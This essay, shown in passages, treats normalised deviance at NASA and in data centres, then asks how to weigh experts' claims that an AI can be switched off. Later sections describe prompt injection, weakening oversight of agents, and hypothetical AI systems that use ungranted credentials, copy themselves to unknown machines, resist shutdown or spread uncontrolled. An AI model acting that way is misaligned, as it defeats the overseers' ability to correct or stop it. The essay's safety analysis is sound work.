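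They also had technical reasons to feel reassured. Each joint had a second O-ring, which had always stopped the gas from escaping, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. Engineers had added heat-resistant putty as another sealant. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the shuttle kept returning, so the engineers' repeated fixes seemed to work.

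The warnings were much harder to read at the time than in hindsight. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by a repair and then several flights without damage. Others were weak, because the damage seemed to have an unusual cause unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. One booster manager told Vaughan that "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings", so he spent far more time on parachute problems, which could cause an expensive booster to sink.

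Before Challenger's final launch, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. That record would not be surprising even if each flight had a 3% chance of disaster. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters objected because the forecast was unusually cold. They didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, who went ahead.

### Was anyone breaking the rules?

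A presidential commission portrayed NASA's managers as having knowingly taken a chance and broken the agency's rules to keep to the schedule. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan expected to agree, since she was looking for a case of organisational misconduct. But when she studied three of the most controversial alleged violations, she found that staff had followed NASA's rules each time.

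After extensive O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, which required an extra review before a flight. A manager waived the constraint before every remaining flight that year. Each waiver was a signed record that allowed an exception after that review, but the commission mistook the waivers for evidence that he had ignored a ban on launching.

Feynman was also astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the boosters' engineering charts. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. She then found that a document written before the first flight had required engineers to decide whether the risks they could not remove were acceptable. Even the word "catastrophe", which one engineer used in a 1985 warning about the joints, was an official category that covered more than 700 parts.

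Vaughan therefore blames a working culture that everyone accepted. Managers and engineers had agreed that the erosion was tolerable, and the engineers who opposed the final launch had helped write the earlier assessments. They had learned in their profession to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety, and budget cuts by the White House and Congress had made those compromises more severe. Senior reviewers could have intervened, but they depended on the project's own analysis. The lowest level of review involved thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, while the top level involved two pages and ten minutes.

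Other accounts emphasize individual failings more. Before Vaughan's 1996 book, the dominant explanation combined groupthink, in which members of a close team suppress their doubts, with overconfidence among staff who had never seen a death in flight (Astronomy). Jones's *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* says the accident showed that NASA had neglected safety and that its managers had underestimated the shuttle's risk.

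Feynman's inquiry suggests that experience helped people judge the overall risk. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were much closer. But engineers had also signed off on the erosion, so people can know that a machine is dangerous and still misjudge the fault that will destroy it.

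Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank and striking the shuttle for years before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. A few days after the accident, the programme's manager held up a similar piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." In *System Effects*, Vaughan drew on her work for the official investigation to argue that the Challenger and Columbia accidents, 17 years apart, had nearly identical organisational causes. NASA had replaced managers and rewritten procedures after the first accident, which makes it harder to blame only the people involved in the Challenger decision.

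### Overconfidence, negligence and sensible change

Suppose a company keeps a list of every running copy of its AI model, and a team must search each month for copies missing from the list. The first search finds one on a test server. The team determines that it was harmless and records that one stray test copy is tolerable. Two months later the team finds three, and again shows that they did no damage. By the end of the year, the team treats a dozen unlisted copies as normal. It has done every required search, but it no longer has a reliable list to use in an emergency.

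An overconfident engineer in the same company might claim to be 99% sure that the list was complete when it often wasn't. Training could improve the engineer's calibration but wouldn't restore the team's original standard. A new recruit with no strong opinions could learn on the first day that a dozen stray copies is normal. Agreement between colleagues is weak evidence that the standard is sound, because they may have learned it from one another.

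NASA's engineers put a great deal of work into the joints. A 1985 photograph that Vaughan found shows two technicians in surgical scrubs inspecting an O-ring as they fitted it. This differs from negligence, which would mean that someone knew the search was due and signed the form without doing it.

The boundary isn't always this clear, partly because people use the term more loosely than Vaughan's case suggests. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) discusses a Gulfstream jet that crashed on takeoff in 2014 after its pilots had repeatedly ignored procedures, checklists and warning signs. The pilots were breaking their rules, whereas NASA's engineers mostly followed theirs but accepted increasing amounts of damage. Both groups had stopped seeing departures from the original standard as unusual, but stricter enforcement would have helped much more with the pilots.

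Some departures from usual practice are improvements. The company's team might stop searching half the machines after discovering that they have too little memory to run the model. Designers who leave an emergency power off button out of a data centre may also have good reasons, such as avoiding accidental shutdowns.

We can tell a sensible change from normalised deviance by asking whether the evidence for it would look different if the danger were real. Measuring a machine's memory passes this test, because a machine that could run the model would give a different result. A year in which every stray copy turned out to be harmless fails it, because the year before a dangerous one appeared could look the same. NASA's engineers tested and analysed the joints as well as counting successful flights, but they had little data about cold weather, which they needed that night.

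Outsiders may notice a lowered standard more easily than insiders. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* collects stories about software companies in which someone described an ordinary part of their working life and the listener was surprised or horrified. These are anecdotes, and some have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that teams should ask newcomers what seems odd before the newcomers get used to it.

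### What people learn from a lucky escape

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended badly but didn't, largely by chance. It should alert people to a danger without the harm of an accident. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tests the hypothesis that people often count near misses as successes instead.

In one study, students and people who worked for NASA rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure. With worse luck, the same decisions that led to the near miss would have led to a failure.

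In another set of studies, participants operated a simulated rover day by day, with estimates of the damage its wheels might suffer. Those who also read a paragraph about earlier near misses made riskier choices than those who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley think the near misses made the danger feel smaller, even though participants' estimates of its probability did not fall accordingly.

Feeling safer after a near miss can be rational, because surviving provides some information. Suppose an engineer thinks a worn relay is equally likely to have a 1% or a 20% chance of failing each time it is used. After one success, the engineer should lower the probability of the 20% figure from 50% to about 45%. That change is too small to justify treating the relay as sound.

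Experienced people may make the same mistake outside the laboratory. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes research suggesting that pilots are prone to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. The research focused particularly on pilots who fly by sight into weather where they can't see. A pilot who gets through may remember the flight as proof of skill. Pilots are more comparable to operators than students using a simulated rover are, although pilots also risk dying if the next attempt goes wrong.

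The way a near miss is described can change how people respond to later danger. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people underestimated later danger and took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In a later experiment about a hurricane threat, people who learned of an earlier near miss with no harmful consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who learned of no near miss or people who learned of one that included vivid bad news.

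An operator could truthfully say of the same shutdown drill, "We stopped the service in ten minutes," or "We found the last copy only because someone happened to check an old account." Colleagues who hear only the first description would probably feel more confident about the next shutdown than they should.

Organisations can also learn from near misses. *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015) reports research which found that American airlines did so, though not as well as they could. Dillon and Tinsley were among the researchers, so they have found evidence on both sides. Airlines have an advantage over most operators because aviation has an official definition of a near miss and staff know which events to report.

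### Do data centres show the pattern?

Data centre staff often fail to follow procedures before an outage. In Uptime Institute's 2025 analysis, nearly 40% of organisations had suffered a major outage caused by human error in the previous three years. Of these incidents, 85% involved staff not following procedures or flaws in the procedures themselves, according to FMLink's *Uptime’s 7th annual data center outage analysis shows improvement but new risks* (2025). The share caused by a failure to follow procedures had risen by ten percentage points in a year. Uptime didn't know why, but suggested that rapid industry growth had left many regions short of staff.

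In the next year's report, *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), 92% of 220 respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant or worse outages over three years. About a third of these called it a major contributor. Of 199 respondents who chose up to three common ways human error had contributed, 59% chose staff failing to follow procedures and 36% chose incorrect processes or procedures.

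These figures are compatible with normalised deviance, but a skipped procedure alone does not establish it. A tired technician may miss a step once, or a technician may skip one because the instructions describe equipment the company replaced years ago. A skipped step counts as normalised deviance only if the team has come to accept skipping it because earlier omissions did no harm.

In 2025, a procedural error during maintenance of a cooling system at a CyrusOne data centre led to an 11-hour outage that disrupted global trading on CME's exchanges. That description fits either a single slip or a shortcut the crew had used for years. Investigators could tell which it was by checking how the crew had done the same job the previous 20 times.

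Outage surveys also leave out the days when nothing went wrong. Suppose investigators find a skipped step before 59% of a company's outages. If staff skip steps in 5% of all maintenance jobs, skipping looks very dangerous. If they skip steps in 60% of jobs, the survey gives no evidence that skipping makes a difference, though such a high rate would show that staff had largely abandoned the procedures. The company would need to inspect a sample of uneventful jobs to learn how often staff skip steps.

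The answers are self-reports, and Uptime warns that they may vary with a respondent's role. A manager may find it easier to say that staff ignored a procedure than that the procedure was bad. Uptime also sells training, certification and reviews of how companies run their sites, so it benefits commercially if people believe that better management prevents outages. In its 2025 survey, 87% of 98 people who had experienced an impactful outage said that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. That was seven percentage points higher than the year before, but with so few respondents the rise could easily be due to chance.

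Other evidence is more reassuring. The share of respondents who reported an impactful outage in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. Progress has since slowed, which Donnellan and colleagues attribute to a more complex and demanding environment rather than complacency. They may be right, but a survey of outages can't rule out complacency, because a team can relax its standards and still have a good record for years, as NASA did.

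The shortage of equipment puts data centre owners under schedule pressure, as NASA was. To avoid delays, some have bought second-hand equipment or parts from suppliers with no proven record in the industry. Donnellan and colleagues report a belief that this has contributed to several failures. Buying an unproven part can be reasonable, but it would become normalised deviance if the parts that happened to survive became the new standard without proper testing.

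Uptime also runs a confidential database of detailed incident reports from its members. Most of these incidents never became outages. The reports would help answer the question, especially if they included what each site changed afterwards, but Uptime leaves these near misses out of its published outage analysis. So the published data show that procedural failures are common in data centres, but not that teams have come to accept them.

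### Have people relaxed their safeguards on AI?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies are doing this with AI agents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red, defines the problem as a gradual over-reliance on the output of large language models, the AI behind chatbots and most agents. These models are unreliable, and an attacker can manipulate them by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads, a technique called prompt injection.

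Most of the time, nothing goes wrong when companies use AI agents. Rehberger thinks this leads companies to become less careful or stop having people check what an agent does, because "it worked last time". He adds, in passages quoted by Willison (2025) in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for strong security.

Simon Willison, a software engineer with 25 years' experience, describes doing something similar in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (Willison, 2026). He had stopped reviewing every line of code that agents wrote for him, even for software in real use. The agents had become good at simple jobs, and he had started to treat them like another team in a large company, whose code he would examine only if it caused trouble. This made him uncomfortable because a human team, unlike an agent,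 has a reputation to lose. He saw "an element of the normalization of deviance" in it, since each piece of good code that he hadn't checked might lead him to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

It may be sensible to relax some checks after repeated successes. If an agent has written hundreds of simple database queries correctly, reading every line of the next one may waste an expert's time, and automated tests can catch many ordinary mistakes. But those successes are much weaker evidence about what the agent will do when it reads a file written by an attacker, so an engineer who is right to stop reviewing every query could still be wrong to stop checking what the agent does with untrusted files.

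There is also some evidence from groups of engineers. O'Reilly cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, showing that the number of code changes merged without review by a person or an agent rose by 31.3%. Incidents in live software, per merged change, were more than three times as common as in teams that used little AI. These data come closest to measuring a dropped safeguard, but they don't show why teams dropped reviews. Busy teams may have had too much code to read, or may have skipped reviews mainly for trivial changes. The companies that adopted AI fastest may also have had more incidents anyway.

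Watching for trouble can become routine as well. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, compares people who monitor AI agents to an emergency nurse who responds fully to every alarm on the first day but less carefully after weeks of false ones. ppb1701 reports this comparison second-hand in *Smaller Batches Sharper Eyes*. If Brandwine is right, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts will become harder to follow well as false alarms accumulate.

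A fair objection to warnings like these is that they are hard to disprove. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026), Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. He admitted that every six months he predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that it never happened. A sceptic could conclude that the danger is smaller than he thinks, while Rehberger could reply that people are still getting away with taking the risk. Counting attempted attacks and how many the safeguards stopped would be more informative than another six months without a major attack.

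Unlike the attack Willison predicted, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did not involve agents following an outsider's hidden instructions. OpenAI's staff had made repairs and resumed testing, much as NASA repaired the joints and flew again. But this happened over days, and OpenAI's account doesn't establish that its staff had gradually accepted worse behaviour. So the evidence about AI consists of plausible warnings, one engineer's candid account and some suggestive industry data. No study of AI traces a falling standard decision by decision, as Vaughan did at NASA.

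### Why some experienced crews stay alert

Experience doesn't have to make people careless. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where people did dangerous work every day with very few serious accidents. They called these "high-reliability organisations", and the psychologist Karl Weick later helped describe what their crews did differently.

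These crews look for small failures and treat them as signs of larger ones. They distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to the people doing the work, and practise recovering from surprises. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem can make the decision, whatever their rank. In one story that Weick and his colleagues retell, a sailor on an American aircraft carrier reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. Officers sent airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation.

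A data centre might instead discourage people from reporting mistakes. A technician who reports pulling the wrong cable may get a reprimand, even if no customer noticed. The next technician will then keep quiet, and managers will see a clean record.

One weakness of this research is that it began with organisations that had good records. Before 1986, someone might have chosen NASA's shuttle programme for the same reason. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) contrast the high-reliability school with normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are unavoidable in some highly complex systems, and with an engineering-based approach. Good habits can help even if normal accident theory is right. A study described in Space Insider's *Navigating Organizational Pressures Could Reduce Future Spaceflight Accidents, Study Suggests* recommends that NASA adopt high-reliability practices, such as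 constant monitoring for problems, while accepting that it can't prevent every accident.

NASA already had some of these practices on paper. Its review before each flight was adversarial and open to all, but the people at the top saw only a short summary. The agency always stopped flying to repair a fault that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it kept flying with ambiguous faults that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The same people, with the same experience, could therefore respond well to clear warnings and still mishandle ambiguous ones.

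Peter Madsen, who worked on the airline study, found that NASA recorded more near misses and made better use of them when its leaders had strengthened the safety climate and stressed the importance of a project (Design World). Columbia flew at a time when staff were reporting few near misses. This evidence comes from one agency, and leaders who care about safety may also do other things that explain the result. But it fits the experiments, in which people took near misses more seriously when something drew their attention to how badly events could have gone.

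Someone also has to be able to insist on the original standard. After Challenger, the presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff still got their funding from the programmes they oversaw. The Columbia accident investigators found that a single office still managed cost, schedule and safety.

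Experience is more likely to keep a team alert when warnings are clear, staff can report mistakes without punishment and somebody outside the project can stop the work. Breakers and batteries often give operators clear warnings. Early signs that an AI system might resist a shutdown would probably be more like the space shuttle's O-ring damage. For example, an agent might use a credential that nobody had given it, finish its task and do no harm. The people best able to explain the event would usually work for the company that wanted to keep the agent running, and after ten harmless cases they might have a persuasive analysis of why the next one was acceptable.

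## How should an operator's judgment be tested and weighed?

A legislator might hear an operator say "we can always pull the plug" and then hear an AI researcher say that nobody can. The legislator doesn't have time to master both power systems and machine learning, so they have to decide how much to believe each speaker on each point.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence that could justify a novice in trusting one expert over another: the arguments each gives, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and past track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* criticizes this approach but accepts that the obvious alternative, letting novices settle the issue themselves, is extremely unpromising.

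Novices usually can't check the experts' technical claims, so they find the arguments hard to use. They can still notice whether one side can answer the other's points. If the researcher asks about copies in a customer's cloud account and the operator has no reply, that is some evidence that the operator hasn't thought the problem through. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth answer is a poor sign of knowledge, since debaters and coached witnesses can learn to give one.

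Goldman uses probability theory to show that agreement between experts can be worth nothing as evidence. In an invented example, a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain breaker feeds a certain rack. An operator says that it does, and the manager knows that this operator is three times as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false. The odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. A colleague then agrees. If the colleague only read the same drawing as the operator, and would have agreed whether or not the drawing was right, the probability stays at 75%. If the colleague has opened the breaker and watched the rack, and would agree 95% of the time when the claim is true but 5% of the time when it is false, the odds are multiplied by 19, to 57:1, or about 98%.

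The same reasoning applies to AI researchers. Ten researchers who accept the same well-known argument that capable agents avoid shutdown may provide little more evidence than one. They provide more if each has looked for flaws in the argument or run a separate experiment.

Both sides may also have interests that affect what they say. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A data centre company that wants to avoid new rules has a reason to call its existing controls adequate, and its staff may find it awkward to disagree. An AI safety researcher may depend on funders who think the danger is great. Goldman notes that researchers across a whole field can exaggerate their findings to attract money, which is harder for outsiders to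 detect than one person's conflict of interest.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can't predict an eclipse but can look up on the day and see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Similarly, people who can't repair an air-conditioning system can watch a technician name the fault, fix it and restart the machine. An operator can build this kind of record by saying in advance which machines will turn off, and a researcher by predicting how often a particular model will interfere with a shutdown in a test. Neither has a record of stopping an AI system that has spread across many sites.

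### Judging outside one's field

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, which medical trials did not support. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses him as an example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks the evidence or skills to do so well. Ballantyne thinks this happens most easily with "hybridized questions", which draw on more than one field. Whether we can always switch AI off is such a question, so both the operator and the researcher risk trespassing.

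Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer, and thinks they seldom work:

- The other field has no relevant evidence. An operator might dismiss research on AI behaviour as speculation about chatbots, but usually needs to know that research fairly well to judge that it is worthless.
- Evidence from the expert's own field settles the question. Operators can reasonably say that a server without power has stopped, though this doesn't settle whether another server is running a copy. A researcher might argue that a sufficiently capable AI would anticipate anything people tried, but whether software can affect a hard-wired contactor is an electrical question.
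- The expert's skills carry over. Psychologists have found that skills often fail to transfer between settings. In one study, Brazilian children who could do arithmetic while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school.

Some skills do transfer when the new problem has the same underlying structure. In another experiment Ballantyne describes, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when researchers changed the target's depth. By analogy, an operator who understands why one failed service brings down others may predict well what happens when staff cut off an AI system's database. The analogy is weaker if the system changes its behaviour in response.

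Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they also need a good sense of how and to whom to defer. So it is useful to ask an operator who is sure about AI, or a researcher who is sure about data centres, whose opinion would change their mind. Someone who can name a person or team, and explain what that person or team would know, probably has a better idea of where their own knowledge ends.

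Experts can avoid overreaching into each other's fields by making narrower, conditional claims. An operator can say, "If you give me a correct list of racks and an order from my manager, I can have them off in ten minutes." A researcher can say, "If the model has copied itself to machines we don't know about, switching off this building won't stop it." Both statements can be true, and neither makes a claim about the other person's field.

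### Knowing how to do it and knowing how to talk about it

Formal qualifications are an unreliable guide to who is an expert. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) discusses the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, whose hills received radioactive fallout from Chernobyl. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep behaved on those hills and where the rainwater went, and they had farmed near a nuclear plant for decades. On some points they knew more than the government scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice.

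Collins and Evans call the farmers experience-based experts and distinguish several kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to do the work of a field. Those with interactional expertise can discuss the work intelligently with specialists but can't do it. Managers of a large scientific project have referred expertise when they have done similar work in another field and so understand the problems their specialists face.

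A typical operator has the contributory expertise to work on power, cooling or networks, and an AI researcher has the contributory expertise to study how models behave. Either may have learned enough about the other's field to discuss it, and people can mistake that for the ability to work in it. An engineer who has managed major outages may have referred expertise that would help in coordinating an AI shutdown, even without knowing how the model works.

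Collins and Evans argue that two groups can combine what they know if one of them has interactional expertise in the other's field. If neither does, a third person can translate. In an AI company, the translator might be someone who runs the training clusters and talks to both the electricians and the researchers.

They also observe that in scientific disputes, scientists just outside a specialist group often become certain of a result before the specialists do, because they hear a simplified account that omits the arguments. The same may be true of shutdown, though nobody appears to have checked. If so, operators may be more certain than AI researchers about how a model would behave, and AI researchers more certain than operators about what a data centre can do.

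### Splitting the claim into steps

"We can always pull the plug" combines several predictions about whether each step of a shutdown would succeed, and no one person is well placed to make all of them. We can ask each person only about the steps they know. The table lists five steps, each with an invented figure for the chance that it succeeds if all the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Invented chance of success | Whom to ask | Overall chance if this step were certain |
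|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in time | 0.8 | People who monitor AI systems | 0.56 |
| Find every copy | 0.7 | Developers, cloud companies and security staff | 0.64 |
| Obtain authority | 0.9 | Managers, officials and lawyers | 0.50 |
| Cut power | 0.99 | Operators | 0.45 |
| Keep the system off | 0.9 | All of the above | 0.50 |

An operator may be more accurate than anyone else involved and still have little effect on the estimated chance of a complete shutdown. That chance is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.45. Raising the operator's 0.99 to 1 increases it only from 0.449 to 0.454, while raising the 0.7 chance that people would find every copy to 1 increases it to 0.64.

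The table also helps to locate a disagreement. An AI researcher who accepts every other figure but puts the chance of finding every copy at 0.05 will calculate an overall chance of about 3%. The researcher and the operator would then agree about electricity and disagree only about the chance of finding every copy.

Each question should include a site, a deadline and a starting point, for example: "You have a correct list of 30 racks in this hall and a shutdown order you accept. What is the chance that all 30 racks and their battery supply are off within 15 minutes?"

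Splitting the claim into steps doesn't make the estimate for each step reliable, and multiplying the estimates compounds any bias they share. Leaving out a step is also a problem, because it has the same effect as giving that step a probability of 1.

### Why each figure depends on the earlier steps

A capable AI system could cause several failures at once, so we can't ask people about each step in isolation and multiply their answers. The second figure has to be the chance of finding every copy given that somebody noticed in time, or P(find | notice). Each later figure has to be the chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded.

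Suppose, again with invented figures, that the AI system is careless about hiding in 75 of 100 incidents and skilled at it in the other 25.

| | Careless systems | Skilled systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| People notice in time | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| They then find every copy | 54 | 2 | 56 |

People notice 80 of the 100 incidents and find every copy in 56 of those 80, so the chance of finding every copy once an incident is noticed is 0.7, as in the first table. If a security team had instead considered all 100 incidents, including those nobody would notice, the same success rates against each kind of system (75% and 25%) would have led it to estimate its chance of finding every copy at 0.625. Multiplying that by 0.8 gives 0.50, which is lower than the correct 0.56. This result is too low because it counts the skilled systems against the team twice, since most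 of them go unnoticed and the 0.8 already accounts for that.

A shutdown needs every step to work, so an incident in which three steps fail is no worse than one in which a single step fails. This may seem surprising because failures that happen together are dangerous when any one safeguard would be enough.

The more common mistake is probably to imagine only careless systems. The first two steps succeed in 54 of those 75 incidents (72%), but in only 2 of the 25 with a skilled system (8%). An operator who has only dealt with ordinary software may be thinking of the first group, while a researcher who worries about deception may be thinking of the second. The 56% average describes neither group, so it is better to ask for separate estimates for a system that isn't resisting and one that is, and to discuss separately how likely each kind is.

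Success at one step can also make a later one harder. A search for copies may alert the system, and waiting for a judge's approval gives it time to make more. The operator's 0.99 should therefore be the chance of cutting power after those delays, when the system may expect the shutdown. If the operator based the figure on routine maintenance, it doesn't measure that chance.

### When the system is at one known site

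The operator's estimate counts for much more if the AI system has never left one building. Suppose a laboratory runs a model with no outside connection, and staff have already seen it misbehave. They don't need to detect the problem or search for copies, and the site manager can probably approve the shutdown.

| | System that may have spread | System at one known site |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in time | 0.8 | 1 |
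| Find every copy | 0.7 | 1 |
| Obtain authority | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Cut power | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Keep the system off | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| **Overall chance** | **0.45** | **0.96** |
| Overall chance if the operator's 0.99 should have been 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Share of all failures that happen at the power step | Less than 1% | About 25% |

These figures are invented too, but they show why the same person's judgment deserves different weight in different cases. At the known site, an overconfident operator could make a 22% risk of failure look like 4%, so it would be worth paying to test the batteries and breakers before relying on that 0.99. For the system that may have spread, the company would do better to spend the same money on finding copies.

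The claim that nobody can pull the plug is also much harder to defend at the known site. The researcher would need to explain how the model could stop people from cutting the power, or persuade them not to. But the operator can't establish from the power room that the model never left the site. That depends on network records and the security staff who check them, and if either is wrong, the whole second column is wrong.

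### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Operators may give different figures for the same step, and averaging them gives careless operators as much weight as careful ones. Roger Cooke, whose study of space-system experts found that their ranges missed the true value far too often, developed a method called the Classical Model that gives better judges more weight.

Analysts ask the experts two sets of questions. The first asks about the quantities the analysts want to know, which nobody can yet measure. The second contains calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analysts have or will soon get. For each quantity, an expert usually gives low, middle and high figures. The true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, below the middle figure half the time and below the high figure 95% of the time.

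Each expert then gets two scores, which Colson and Cooke (2017) explain in detail in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Statistical accuracy is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would have done at least as badly as the expert. Informativeness is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The analysts multiply the two scores to get a weight, and usually give no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff.

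For example, one operator might score 0.4 for accuracy and 1.0 for informativeness, for a product of 0.4. A second operator, who gives much narrower ranges that often miss, scores 0.02 and 2.0, for a product of 0.04. The first gets about 91% of the weight and the second 9%, or nothing if the cutoff is 0.05. The method therefore penalises operators who give narrow ranges to seem competent, and it gives little credit for ranges too wide to be useful.

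Experts differ a great deal on these scores. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of accuracy.

To test whether the differences were just luck, the researchers shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers still estimated that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

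Researchers can rarely test the method on the questions that prompted a study, because the answers seldom become known. They usually set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights. Performance weighting beat equal weighting on accuracy and informativeness combined in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 in the larger set. Its advantage came from narrower ranges. On accuracy alone, it scored slightly worse than equal weighting on the held-back questions (0.43 against 0.54).

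Asking each operator for a range also helps, because a single number leaves out useful information. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, and the true number was 200. When the analysts combined the experts' full ranges and took the middle of the result, they got close to 200, whether or not they weighted the experts by performance.

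Goldman's advice to look for interests applies to this evidence too, since Cooke invented the method and helped write both validation papers. Earlier checks by other researchers gave mixed results. Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis but not in a larger one. Colson and Cooke reply that these checks removed one question at a time, which biases the comparison against performance weights. Their explanation is reasonable, but the later results would be more reassuring if independent researchers had obtained them.

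The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one test. The weights of seven of those eight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions the analysts held back. Hanea and Nane also call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and Cooke and colleagues think the hardest part is finding qualified analysts.

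Good calibration questions for operators are easy to find. Operators could estimate how many minutes the batteries will power a hall at its present load, how many of the next 40 breakers tested will have the wrong label, or how long the storage system will take to restart. AI researchers could estimate how many times in 100 trials a new model will interfere with a shutdown script, or how many simulated attacks a monitor will miss. In each case, someone can run the test and score the estimates.

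But scores on these questions are only a guide to an operator's judgment on similar steps. An operator who answers battery questions well shouldn't get extra weight on whether a minister would approve a shutdown, so each step needs its own questions and weights. Nobody has known answers to test operators against on stopping a capable, resisting system at many sites. The scores can still identify people who are generally honest about uncertainty, though that honesty may not carry over to this problem.

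### Finding the step that everyone left out

Scoring doesn't show whether the list of steps is complete. A panel of operators could overlook a missing step, just as experienced mechanics overlooked the branches missing from a chart of car faults.

A premortem is an easy way to look for what is missing. Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders, devised it for teams about to commit to a plan. The team leader asks each person to imagine that the plan has failed and to write down why. For a shutdown plan, the instruction might be: "It is tomorrow morning. We cut the power to every rack on the list, and the AI is still running. What happened?" One person may write that a customer had a copy, and another that the night shift turned a rack back on to fix an unrelated fault.

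People should write their answers before they hear anyone else's. Otherwise, the first confident speaker may influence the rest, and ten similar answers will be worth little more than one. The exercise also makes it easier for junior staff to criticise a plan, because the leader has asked them to find problems. It can't measure how likely any of the problems are, and a team may produce an alarming list of things that would almost never happen. The next step is to check whatever can be checked easily, such as whether the customer really has a copy.

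Outside reviewers can find mistakes that a whole team shares if they look at different evidence, for example by tracing the cables, asking the cloud company for its own list of accounts and talking to the night shift. A reviewer who only reads the company's drawings and agrees with them adds almost nothing. It also helps if the company can't easily replace a reviewer whose findings it dislikes, since NASA's safety staff had trouble asserting themselves when they depended on the programmes they oversaw.

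The review team needs at least one person who understands the equipment, one who understands the model, and one who can talk to both. An electrician alone might approve a plan that reliably cuts power, but to the wrong racks.

### What a simulated crisis can test

Tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary emergency, are most useful for the steps that involve decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of one that RAND ran four times in 2025 with different players. They played senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation.

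In the first half, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

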